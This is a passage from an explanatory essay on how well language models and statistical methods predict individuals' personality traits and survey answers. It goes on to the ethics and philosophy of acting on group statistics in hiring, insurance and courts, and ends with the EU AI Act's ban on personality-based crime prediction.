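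The models' scores agreed with the speakers' ratings of themselves about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better. The average of all seven models' scores agreed best. The scores were also related to the speakers' daily behaviour and mental health, so they reflected more than how the speakers describe themselves.

Other researchers who discuss the study call the agreement moderate, a word they use for correlations between .3 and .5. Self-ratings typically correlate at .5, the top of that range, with ratings by somebody who knows the person well. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the study included just over 160 people. Even if they had all been in one sample, an observed correlation of .50 would have had a 95% confidence interval from about .37 to .61.

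The study did not test whether AI understands people better than their close family and friends do. The university's article explains this, but opens by suggesting that AI may. Wright's team did not ask the participants' friends to rate them. The team instead compared the models with levels of agreement from earlier research on other people, who may have been easier or harder to judge.

#### Interviews that revealed little

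*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results. The study used interviews with 555 American adults, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had experienced an injury or other trauma, and students. Interviewers asked about the previous day, stressful experiences and how people coped with them. The researchers gave the transcripts to four language models (GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model) and compared the results with a ten-item questionnaire completed by 518 of the participants.

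The highest correlation between any model's trait scores and the questionnaire was .25, for conscientiousness. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help.

One participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and meetings with friends. A model predicted an extraversion score of 4.5 out of 5, but the participant's own score was 2. This is the same mistake as inferring Kim's personality from one busy month.

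The models' answers were very consistent, which could easily mislead a user. When GPT-4.1 mini scored the same interviews three times, its trait scores agreed almost perfectly. Different models also agreed with one another far better than any of them agreed with the participants, so a user who checked one chatbot's assessment against another's would probably find that the two agreed. But the models were trained on much of the same text and may share the same stereotypes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

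Zhu's team made the task harder than necessary by deleting very common words from the transcripts before giving them to the models. Standard lists of such words include "I" and "not", so "I'm not lazy" may have become "lazy". *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) later tested GPT-5 mini on the interviews in conversational form, with the interviewers' questions included, but the best correlation was only .16, and the correlation for extraversion was −.09.

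The questionnaire is a more serious limitation. With two questions per trait, its reliability ranged from about .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness. Even perfect predictions of people's true scores could not correlate above .66 with measured openness or .83 with measured conscientiousness. Low reliability reduces the correlations but cannot explain why they would be near zero.

The results probably differ from Wright's for several reasons. Video diaries cover many days, so one unusual week matters less, and people who talk freely may reveal more than people who answer questions about a frightening event. Wright's team also averaged the results of seven models. Neither study shows whether language models can predict personality in general.

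#### A correlation of .72

The same 2026 paper contains the highest correlation in this literature. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the participants' interviews and questionnaire scores, then tested it on the other 20%, about 104 people. They did this twice with the same settings.

| Trait | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .69 | .72 |
| Agreeableness | .63 | .63 |
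| Neuroticism | .42 | .40 |
| Extraversion | .39 | .17 |
| Openness | −.09 | −.14 |

A correlation of .72 is well above what close friends usually achieve. It comes from people whose data were not used to train the model, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it. With 104 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .61 to .80.

However, the participants came from five different studies, and their interviews covered different topics, such as fires for firefighters and illness for patients. If firefighters were on average more conscientious than patients, a model could do well by identifying each person's study from the topic and predicting that group's average, without detecting any differences between people in the same group. If half of the variance in conscientiousness lay between the five groups, predicting the group averages alone would give a correlation of .71.

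The published correlations are for all five groups together, so we cannot tell from them how much of the .72 arose in this way. There is a hint in a simpler model that Zhu and colleagues also tried, where training on 82 people gave a correlation of .58 for conscientiousness but training on all 414 gave .48. They suggest that an untuned setting may be responsible. Still, learning subtle signs of conscientiousness should take many people, whereas 82 are plenty for learning what firefighters talk about. Researchers could test this by calculating the correlation among firefighters only, or by trying the model on a sixth group.

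#### Does the text make any difference?

A model's estimate of Kim may be fairly accurate simply because most people are fairly average. To check for this, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, asked GPT-4 and three small open models to fill in a 60-item questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users would. The models sometimes had the user's posts and sometimes had no information about the user.

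The posts often made little difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 points with the posts and 0.58 without them. Gemma, one of the small models, had an error of 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without. The posts helped a lot in a few cases, but mainly where the model's answers without them had been very poor. Llama's error for agreeableness, for example, fell from 1.33 to 0.68.

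A low average error also hid large errors for some people. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. These Facebook users were very open as a group, so a model that described everyone as open would be right about most of them but badly wrong about the rest.

Larger errors for unusual people do not by themselves show that a model is faulty, because even the best possible predictions stay closer to the average than people's actual scores do. The comparison with predictions made without text is stronger evidence against the models, but it is not conclusive, because Di Cursi and colleagues reported errors and not correlations. A model can rank people better with their posts than without them while its average error hardly changes.

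In their earlier paper, Di Cursi and colleagues asked five models for yes-or-no judgements of whether a trait was present, using essays, Facebook posts and Reddit comments. No combination of model and instructions was consistently reliable. Detailed descriptions of the traits reduced the number of unusable answers but made the models more likely to label a trait as present.

### Predicting a person's answers

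Some researchers build a "digital twin" of a person by giving a language model hundreds of facts about them and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to build twins from people's answers to about 500 questions, including 19 personality tests. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics to luxury goods.

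The twins were about 75% accurate. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 83%. Random answers would have scored 63%. Twins given only 14 facts, such as age, sex and income, did practically as well as twins given all 500 answers.

However, when Peng's team correlated the twins' answers with those of the real people for each outcome, the average correlation was .20. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins did contain some information about individuals, and more personal detail raised the correlation. For one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the full set of answers raised it from .11 to .56, while accuracy rose only from 89% to 91% because most answers were close together to begin with.

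A correlation of .20 is weak, but it required no human answers to the new questions. Peng and colleagues estimate that a conventional statistical model would need answers from about 180 people to each new question to do as well. The twins worked better for social questions and personality measures than for political questions. They were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views, so the average of .20 may overstate their accuracy for people outside those groups.

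#### Comparing twins with the average answer

Ahn and colleagues used four datasets to compare language models with an even simpler method, which predicts that each person will give the other participants' average answer.

| Answers to predict | Accuracy of the language model | Accuracy of giving everyone the average | Individual differences the model explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
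| Questions that people answered twice | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Political attitudes in an American election survey | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| 40 held-back social science studies | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

In all four, predictions that ignored the individual were slightly more accurate than the model's. The last column shows how much of the variation around the average answer each model explained. This is the better measure of whether a model can tell people apart, though it does not always cover exactly the same questions as the other columns.

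No method could explain all of this variation, because people do not always give the same answer twice. In the second dataset, about 2,000 people answered the same 49 questions again after roughly four weeks. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation was stable, which is the most any method could explain. The model explained 5.3%, so inconsistent answers were not the main reason it did poorly.

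Stable general tendencies, such as giving higher ratings than other people whatever the question, accounted for only about 6% of all the variation. Another 55% or so was stable but specific to the question. Kim might, for example, be unusually keen on one policy and unusually hostile to another that most people regard as similar. The model captured about a tenth of these specific differences, while a person's own answer from four weeks earlier captured more than half.

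The five traits describe broad tendencies, but people also differ in many specific ways that the traits do not cover. This makes it hard to deduce a person's opinions from a personality profile. Even if we knew exactly how extraverted Kim is, we still would not know most of Kim's answers to other questions.

#### A more successful twin

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, reached a much higher correlation, with a best average of .59. They used a long-running German household survey with more than 900 answers per person, and asked three openly available models to predict 183 held-back answers for each of 500 participants. More information about a person improved the predictions, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and the models did better with the person's actual answers than with a written summary.

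The figure is high partly because of what the models had to predict. The survey covers subjects such as work, family, household equipment and use of time, and some answers can often be predicted from others. If we know that somebody has two small children and a part-time job, we can guess a lot about how they spend the day. Peng's team asked their twins about new experiments, which is a harder test. The figure of .59 was also the best of 60 combinations of model and method, so luck may have raised it, though probably not by much with so many answers.

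The German result shows that language models can predict an individual's survey answers fairly well when they have plenty of closely related information. It doesn't show that they can predict traits, and nobody has 900 answers from Kim to give a model.

### Reproducing the pattern but not the person

Some results show how well models reproduce correlations across a group, though they can sound like predictions of individuals. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave language models the Big Five answers of 816 people and asked the models to complete nine other psychological questionnaires as those people would. The pattern of correlations between questionnaires in the models' answers closely matched the pattern in the real answers, with an R² above .88.

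This R² measures how closely the predicted correlations between questionnaires match the real ones. It can be high even when the predictions for individuals are poor. Suppose we took the 816 people's real answers and gave each complete set to somebody else at random. Every correlation between questionnaires would stay the same, so the R² would be 1, but the shuffled answers would be worthless as predictions of individuals. Similarly, a model can correctly predict that anxious people tend to be lonely without being able to predict whether a particular anxious person is lonely.

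Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, tested this kind of knowledge by asking people and AI models to guess how strongly answers to different personality questions correlate. The models beat the vast majority of laypeople and of academic experts. This ability could help psychologists design questionnaires, but it concerns only the first premise of the argument about Kim, the correlation across people.

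Language models also do very well with celebrities. When researchers asked ChatGPT-4 to rate the personalities of 226 public figures, its ratings correlated between .76 and .87 with the average ratings of 600 people. But the model's training data included what journalists, biographers and fans had written about these figures' characters. The researchers also compared its ratings with the celebrities' public images rather than with questionnaires the celebrities had filled in. The model would have neither advantage with Kim, who isn't a public figure.

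### What the best results mean for one person

The table applies these correlations to a person whose model estimate is 2 SD above the average estimate. The last column uses the same formula as the interval for Kim's phone recording, so it assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that new people resemble those in the study.

| Source of the estimate | Correlation with self-report | Chance that the person scores above average | 95% interval for the person's score |
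|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, GPT-5 mini, best trait | .16 | 63% | −1.6 to +2.3 |
| Facebook posts, GPT-4, average of five traits | .31 | 74% | −1.2 to +2.5 |
| Facebook Likes, extraversion | .40 | 81% | −1.0 to +2.6 |
| A close friend's rating, or a model as good as one | .50 | 88% | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Interviews, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, conscientiousness | .72 | 98% | +0.1 to +2.8 |

If the correlation of .72 held up among new people, an employer could be almost certain that somebody with such an extreme estimate was more conscientious than average. But most people's estimates are not extreme. For a person whom the model places exactly in the middle, the interval would extend 1.36 SD in each direction, or from about 1.0 to 4.5 on the interview study's 1-to-5 scale.

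#### What would raise the correlation

Longer questionnaires would raise the correlations a little because they measure traits more reliably, just as better measurement of extraversion would strengthen its link with Kim's conversation time. For example, if a model's predictions correlate .25 with conscientiousness scores whose reliability is .69, they would correlate about .30 with perfectly reliable scores.

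More text helps up to a point. In the interviews, the first 100 words were almost useless, and 1,000 words gave somewhat better correlations than the full transcripts, which averaged about 3,000 words. Peters and Matz found that most of the benefit came well before the 200th status update. Further posts on the same platform probably add little, like extra months of Kim's phone data.

Accuracy also depends on what people are talking about. In a later experiment by Peters's team, which Di Cursi and colleagues describe, 600 Americans chatted with GPT-4. The estimates correlated about .45 with self-reports when the chatbot's task was to assess personality, and least when it acted as an ordinary assistant. A chatbot assessing personality can ask directly whether somebody enjoys parties, which is more like giving a questionnaire than inferring traits from everyday behaviour.

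Models also predict personality much better when they are trained on people whose scores are known. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that, in a large sample of written answers, agreement with self-reports rose as researchers adapted the model more closely to the task. Models without any such training did worst. However, a closely adapted model may lose more of its accuracy when the people or the questions change.

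Newer models may do better too. GPT-5 mini, the newest model in the interview studies, dates from August 2025 and was a small model even then. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, but were not tested in any of the studies here. They might treat a week of recruitment events as unusual and not classify the person as an extravert because of it. But on the interviews, the more capable GPT-5 mini did no better than the older GPT-4.1 mini. And if Kim's messages contain little evidence about Kim's conscientiousness, even a much better model could not predict it well from them.

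A good questionnaire is more precise than any model in the table, as long as the person answers honestly. Models based on digital traces are most tempting when the person is unavailable, unwilling or unaware, and in those cases their estimates are hard to check.

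## What group statistics do justify: decisions, probabilities and beliefs

People often have to act on weak evidence about somebody. An employer has to choose between applicants, and a parole board has to decide whether to release a prisoner. We usually want a probability to help us choose what to do while the outcome is uncertain. Mossman thinks critics of group statistics go wrong by assuming that a probability is meant to predict what one person will do.

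A short formula gives the lowest probability worth acting on. Suppose a conference organiser is thinking of asking Kim to welcome strangers at the door. The organiser gains an amount b if Kim is more extraverted than average and loses an amount c if Kim is not. If p is the probability that Kim is, asking Kim is the better choice on average when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means

p > c / (b + c)

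If the loss would be twice the gain, p must be above 67%, so the 74% from the phone recording is enough. If the loss would be nine times the gain, p must be above 90%, and the organiser should ask somebody else or find out more about Kim. Either way, the organiser can decide without settling whether Kim is an extravert.

### Hiring with a weak test

Suppose 300 people apply for 100 jobs, and the employer can either pick at random or hire the 100 most conscientious. If conscientiousness correlates .25 with job performance, the results are roughly as follows.

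| | Top third in performance | Middle third | Bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people picked at random | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| The 100 most conscientious | 44 | 33 | 24 |
| The other 200 | 56 | 67 | 76 |

The test raises the share of top performers among the new staff from 33% to about 44%, but the employer still turns away 56 of the 100 best applicants. Mõttus gives this as a warning to employers who would hate to lose outstanding people, although picking at random would turn away 67 of the 100.

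The employer's profit depends on the average performance of the people hired. The most conscientious third score 1.09 SD above the average applicant. By the formula for the best guess, they perform .25 × 1.09, or 0.27 SD, better on average than people picked at random. If one SD of performance is worth $10,000 a year, the 100 new employees are worth about $270,000 a year more than 100 picked at random. Testing all 300 applicants at $50 each costs $15,000.

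The advantage is hard to see in any single case. Someone hired by the test will outperform someone picked at random only about 58% of the time. But if one branch of the company hires 100 people by the test and another hires 100 at random, the first branch will have the better average performance about 97% of the time.

H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell made this kind of calculation easy in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests in Selection* (1939). They thought that measures such as Hull's "forecasting efficiency" had made people too pessimistic about using tests in hiring. To use their tables, an employer needs the correlation between test and performance, the share of applicants who would do the job satisfactorily, and the share of applicants the company will hire. The tables then give the share of the new staff who will be satisfactory. For a correlation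 of .25, the same calculation gives these results:

| Satisfactory among all applicants | If the employer hires the top 10% | If the employer hires the top 50% | If the employer hires the top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 13% | 11% |
| 50% | 67% | 58% | 52% |
| 90% | 96% | 93% | 91% |

The test is most useful to an employer who can reject nearly all applicants and half of whose hires would succeed without it. It is almost useless to one who has to hire nine applicants out of ten. An employer therefore can't judge from a correlation alone whether a test is worth buying.

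An insurer can profit from a much weaker relation. Suppose half of its customers are careless drivers and half are careful, and each year 12% of the careless drivers and 8% of the careful ones make a claim. The correlation between carelessness and claiming is only about .07. But if a claim costs $5,000, a careless driver costs the insurer an average of $600 a year and a careful one $400. An insurer that charges everybody $500 will lose its careful drivers to a competitor that charges them $450. Under separate prices, every careless driver would pay more, although 88% of them make no claim in a given year.

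Advertisers can tolerate even more errors. If better targeting raises the share of viewers who buy from 1% to 1.2%, the advertiser sells a fifth more with the same number of adverts, although nearly 99 viewers in 100 still buy nothing.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of formulas for about a century, and the experts have rarely been more accurate. Many employers would still rather trust an experienced interviewer than a formula.

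According to Grove and Meehl, the sociologist Ernest Burgess made the earliest such comparison, in a 1928 study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

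In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test and school grades. The counsellors also had other tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

Meehl collected about 20 such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He counted one as a win for the clinicians, but it turned out to contain a statistical error and should have been a draw. In all the others, the statistical method did as well or better. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had 136 studies, covering subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted a win only when the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

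| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| The formula did better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| The experts did better | 8 |

The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and the experts' training and experience made little difference. In most of the studies, the experts had more information than the formula. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The philosophers Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, call the general finding the "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling".

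These studies test how to combine information, not who should collect it. In 1941 Phyllis Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient. Judging from the published percentages, the scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the correct category out of five, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The staff's impressions were evidently useful, but adding them up worked better than discussing them at a conference.

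A formula can also predict better than an expert and still predict poorly. If an interviewer's ratings correlate .15 with job performance and a test's scores correlate .25, the employer should prefer the test, but will still be wrong about most of the people the test identifies as top performers.

Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but we know that he has just broken his leg. The difficulty is recognising genuine exceptions like this one. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians free to make exceptions make too many of them.

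#### "But this person is unique"

Clinicians have also objected that statistics describe groups, while their own patient is a unique individual. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a patient who is considering a risky operation and asks how often it works and how often people die from it. If the doctor who recommended the operation replied that percentages are irrelevant because nobody else is exactly like this patient, the patient would rightly be annoyed. They think the objection is tempting because it suggests that a clinician who treats the patient as an individual will know what is going to happen, which clinicians almost never know.

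They also imagine a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two six-chamber revolvers. One has five bullets and the other has one. The prisoner will either live or die, but should obviously choose the revolver with one bullet.

The example is convincing because we know exactly what is in each revolver. With a patient or a job applicant, we also have to choose a comparison group, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. That makes the right probability uncertain, but it doesn't justify ignoring probabilities. A clinician who relies on experience instead of statistics is also comparing the patient with earlier patients, but without having counted them.

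### Who bears the errors

In the hiring example, the employer gets the benefit of the test, while the applicants bear most of its errors. Top performers as a group do better with the test, since 44 of them get jobs instead of the 33 expected if the employer picked at random. But the 56 whom the employer turns away do worse, because random selection would have given each of them a one-in-three chance of a job.

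The employer may never discover that it rejected an applicant who would have been excellent, because that person goes to work elsewhere or remains unemployed. If it checks only the people it hired, the only errors it will see are bad hires.

Errors also do more harm when many employers make the same ones. If ten employers use the same test, all ten will reject the same 56 people. If each used a different method that missed 56% of top performers, and their errors were unrelated, all ten would reject only about 0.3% of top performers. Real methods share some errors, so the true figure would be higher, but someone rejected by one method could still pass another.

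In criminal justice, both kinds of error can be serious. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk that people would reoffend. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that an investigation found it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, which would be about 11,000 a year. The algorithm also relied on outdated data and risked discriminating against people. The justice ministry told the service to change the algorithm or stop using it.

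Someone may lose their freedom if such a tool wrongly rates them as dangerous, or become a victim if it wrongly rates another person as harmless. An error rate of 25% alone is not a reason for the service to go back to unaided judgement, because probation officers might be wrong more often. But an average error rate doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common or whether some groups suffer more of them.

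Anyone using the formula p > c / (b + c) has to decide whose losses to include in c. An employer that counts only its own losses will set a different cutoff from one that also counts the harm to rejected applicants. Group statistics can provide p, but not how much weight to give each error.

### From a probability to a belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Someone with a 90% credence that Kim is an extravert still takes seriously the possibility that Kim is not, while someone who flatly believes it treats the question as closed. They tell other people that Kim is an extravert, draw further conclusions from it and stop looking for evidence.

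Believing whatever has a probability of at least 90% can lead to contradictions. Suppose ten unrelated people each have a 90% chance of being extraverts. By this rule we should believe that each of them is an extravert, and therefore, it seems, that all ten are. But the chance that all ten are extraverts is only .9¹⁰, or 35%. Henry Kyburg raised this problem in 1961 with a lottery in which each ticket will almost certainly lose but one must win. With a threshold of 99%, the same contradiction arises with a larger group.

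Lotteries also suggest that we don't usually decide what to believe by looking for a high probability. Someone with one of a million tickets doesn't normally conclude before the draw that it will lose. But once a newspaper prints a different winning number, they believe it and throw the ticket away, even though newspapers probably misprint numbers more than once in a million times.

#### The gatecrashers

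L. Jonathan Cohen applied the problem to civil trials in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Suppose 1,000 people are watching a rodeo but only 499 of them paid. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. In a civil case they usually have to show only that their claim is more likely than not, and the probability that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1%. So it seems they should win, but then they could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, although 499 of them had paid.

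Cohen concluded that legal proof can't be a matter of ordinary probability. Even if 900 of the 1,000 had climbed the fence, making the probability 90%, many people would still think it wrong to make this spectator pay. Yet they would probably accept the word of a witness who saw the spectator climb over, even if such witnesses were wrong one time in ten. Over many cases, a court would make the same number of mistakes with either kind of evidence.

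In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a court needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. In one of her examples, a taxi forces a driver off the road at night in a town with six red taxis and four green ones. These figures make it 60% likely that the taxi was red, but they would have been the same if a green one had caused the accident. If a witness says the taxi was red, the taxi's colour normally caused the witness to say so.

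By this standard, Kim's phone recording is individualised evidence, since Kim's extraversion is probably one of the things that made Kim talk so much. But the recording is weak evidence, which shows that evidence can have the right causal connection to a person and still leave us very unsure about them.

#### Why statistics seem insufficient

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher describe the difference in terms of sensitivity in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). A belief is sensitive if we would most probably not hold it if it were false. If the spectator had paid, the witness would probably not have reported seeing them on the fence. But the organisers' figures would have been almost exactly the same, so a belief based on them is insensitive.

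They argue that courts should care about sensitivity because it affects incentives. If courts hold people liable because most of the crowd didn't pay, a spectator who pays is just as likely to lose in court as one who doesn't, and so has less reason to pay. They don't think courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake if doing so makes verdicts less accurate. The incentive argument is a good one for conduct that people can choose, but it has less force for personality traits, because people don't decide from day to day how extraverted to be.

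In *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010), Martin Smith instead argues that evidence justifies a belief if it would be abnormal, and so need explaining, for the evidence to be there and the belief to be false. If a witness reports seeing the spectator climb the fence and the spectator had in fact paid, something must have gone wrong, and perhaps the witness lied or mistook one person for another. No such explanation is needed if 900 people climbed the fence and this spectator turns out to be one of the other 100.

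In *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014), Lara Buchak argues that we should blame someone only if we believe they did it, and that even a very high credence may not justify that belief. Suppose someone steals your phone from a room that contained only Jake and Barbara, and you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. If you know nothing else about either of them, your credence that Jake did it should be about 91%, but it would be wrong to blame him on that basis. If Buchak is right, we need beliefs to decide whom to blame, and can't always replace them with percentages.

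In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer is sceptical of the distinction between statistical evidence and evidence about individuals, because he argues that both depend on generalisations. We trust a witness because witnesses with good eyesight, in good light and with no reason to lie are usually right about what they saw. A court that rejects accurate statistics in favour of less accurate testimony will make more mistakes, and people will suffer from them.

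#### Two ways to reach 90%

Personality tests let us compare the two kinds of evidence at the same strength. Suppose first that all we know about Kim is that Kim was born in a village where 90% of people are more extraverted than average. Now suppose that we know nothing about the village, but Kim scored 0.43 SD above average on an extraversion questionnaire with a reliability of .90. This gives a 90% chance that Kim's true score is above average.

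The village and the questionnaire are equally useful for betting. A ticket that pays a dollar if Kim is more extraverted than average is worth 90 cents in both cases, and so is a similar ticket on a penny from the right jar. The conference organiser should also make the same decision in both cases.

Thomson's standard favours the questionnaire, because Kim's extraversion influenced Kim's answers but not Kim's place of birth. The result would be less clear if the group were an amateur theatre club, because extraverts may be more likely to join one. Kim's membership, like Kim's answers, would then be partly an effect of Kim's personality. On this view, how Kim came to be in the group therefore matters more than whether the evidence comes from a group or a test.

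The questionnaire is also more sensitive than the village to how extraverted Kim is. Kim would come from the same village even if Kim were less extraverted than average. But if Kim's true score were exactly average, the chance of scoring at least 0.43 SD above average would be only about 9%, and it would be lower for an introvert.

On Smith's account, by contrast, neither kind of evidence seems to justify a flat belief. If Kim's true score turned out to be slightly below average, ordinary measurement error would be enough to explain the questionnaire result. Nothing need have gone wrong in that case, or when somebody from the village is an introvert. A questionnaire score 2 SD above average would be different, because if Kim were still really an introvert, we would want to know whether Kim had lied or misread the questions.

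Schauer could point out that the questionnaire's 90% is also a group statistic, since it means that 90% of people with Kim's score have a true score above average. He would be right that the probability has to come from other people. But Kim can retake the questionnaire, and if Kim is one of the 10% whose score is misleading, the second result will probably lower the estimate, whereas asking again where Kim was born will give the same answer. This is a practical reason to prefer the questionnaire when we can get one, particularly if a mistake would harm Kim, but it isn't a reason to ignore the village when we have nothing better.

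If the trait were dishonesty instead of extraversion, it would be unfair to resent Kim because most people in the village are dishonest. It would also be odd to resent Kim because of a questionnaire score, however reliable, if Kim had never cheated anyone. Even a justified belief about somebody's character is different from a belief about something they have done.

### A ban on predicting crime from personality

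European law makes a similar distinction for predictions of crime. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, prohibits certain AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the ban covers assessments "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or only on "assessing their personality traits and characteristics". Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate somebody. Companies may not put such a system on the market or into service for this purpose, and using one is also illegal.

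The ban does not cover AI that supports a human judgement about someone's involvement in a crime, if that judgement is already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the ban among eight that took effect in February 2025. A July 2026 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, amended the Act and added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It left the wording on crime prediction unchanged.

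The lawmakers give their reasons in *Recital 42*, on the European Commission's website. They cite the presumption of innocence and write that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour". Their examples of characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

The rule therefore treats group statistics about Kim's village and Kim's questionnaire answers alike, because neither is evidence that Kim has done anything criminal. It also applies regardless of accuracy, so a system that predicted crime from personality alone would be illegal even if it were 90% accurate.

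The ban is narrower than it may sound. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban's scope depends largely on the word "solely". According to the Commission's guidelines, other information can take a system outside the ban, but only if it is real, substantial and meaningful. A tool that also considers a prisoner's criminal convictions is probably legal. The ban doesn't cover predictions about places, such as which streets are likely to have burglaries, or about minor administrative offences. It applies mainly to the police and organisations that act for them, though it can also cover private companies that the law requires to look for crime, such as banks screening customers for money laundering.

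Crime-prediction tools outside the ban usually count as high-risk, so their makers and users must meet requirements such as human oversight. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a guide for businesses.

Employers may still use AI to rank applicants by conscientiousness, since the ban on personality-based prediction covers only predictions of crime. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. According to the same guide, the full requirements for such software apply from 2 December 2027.
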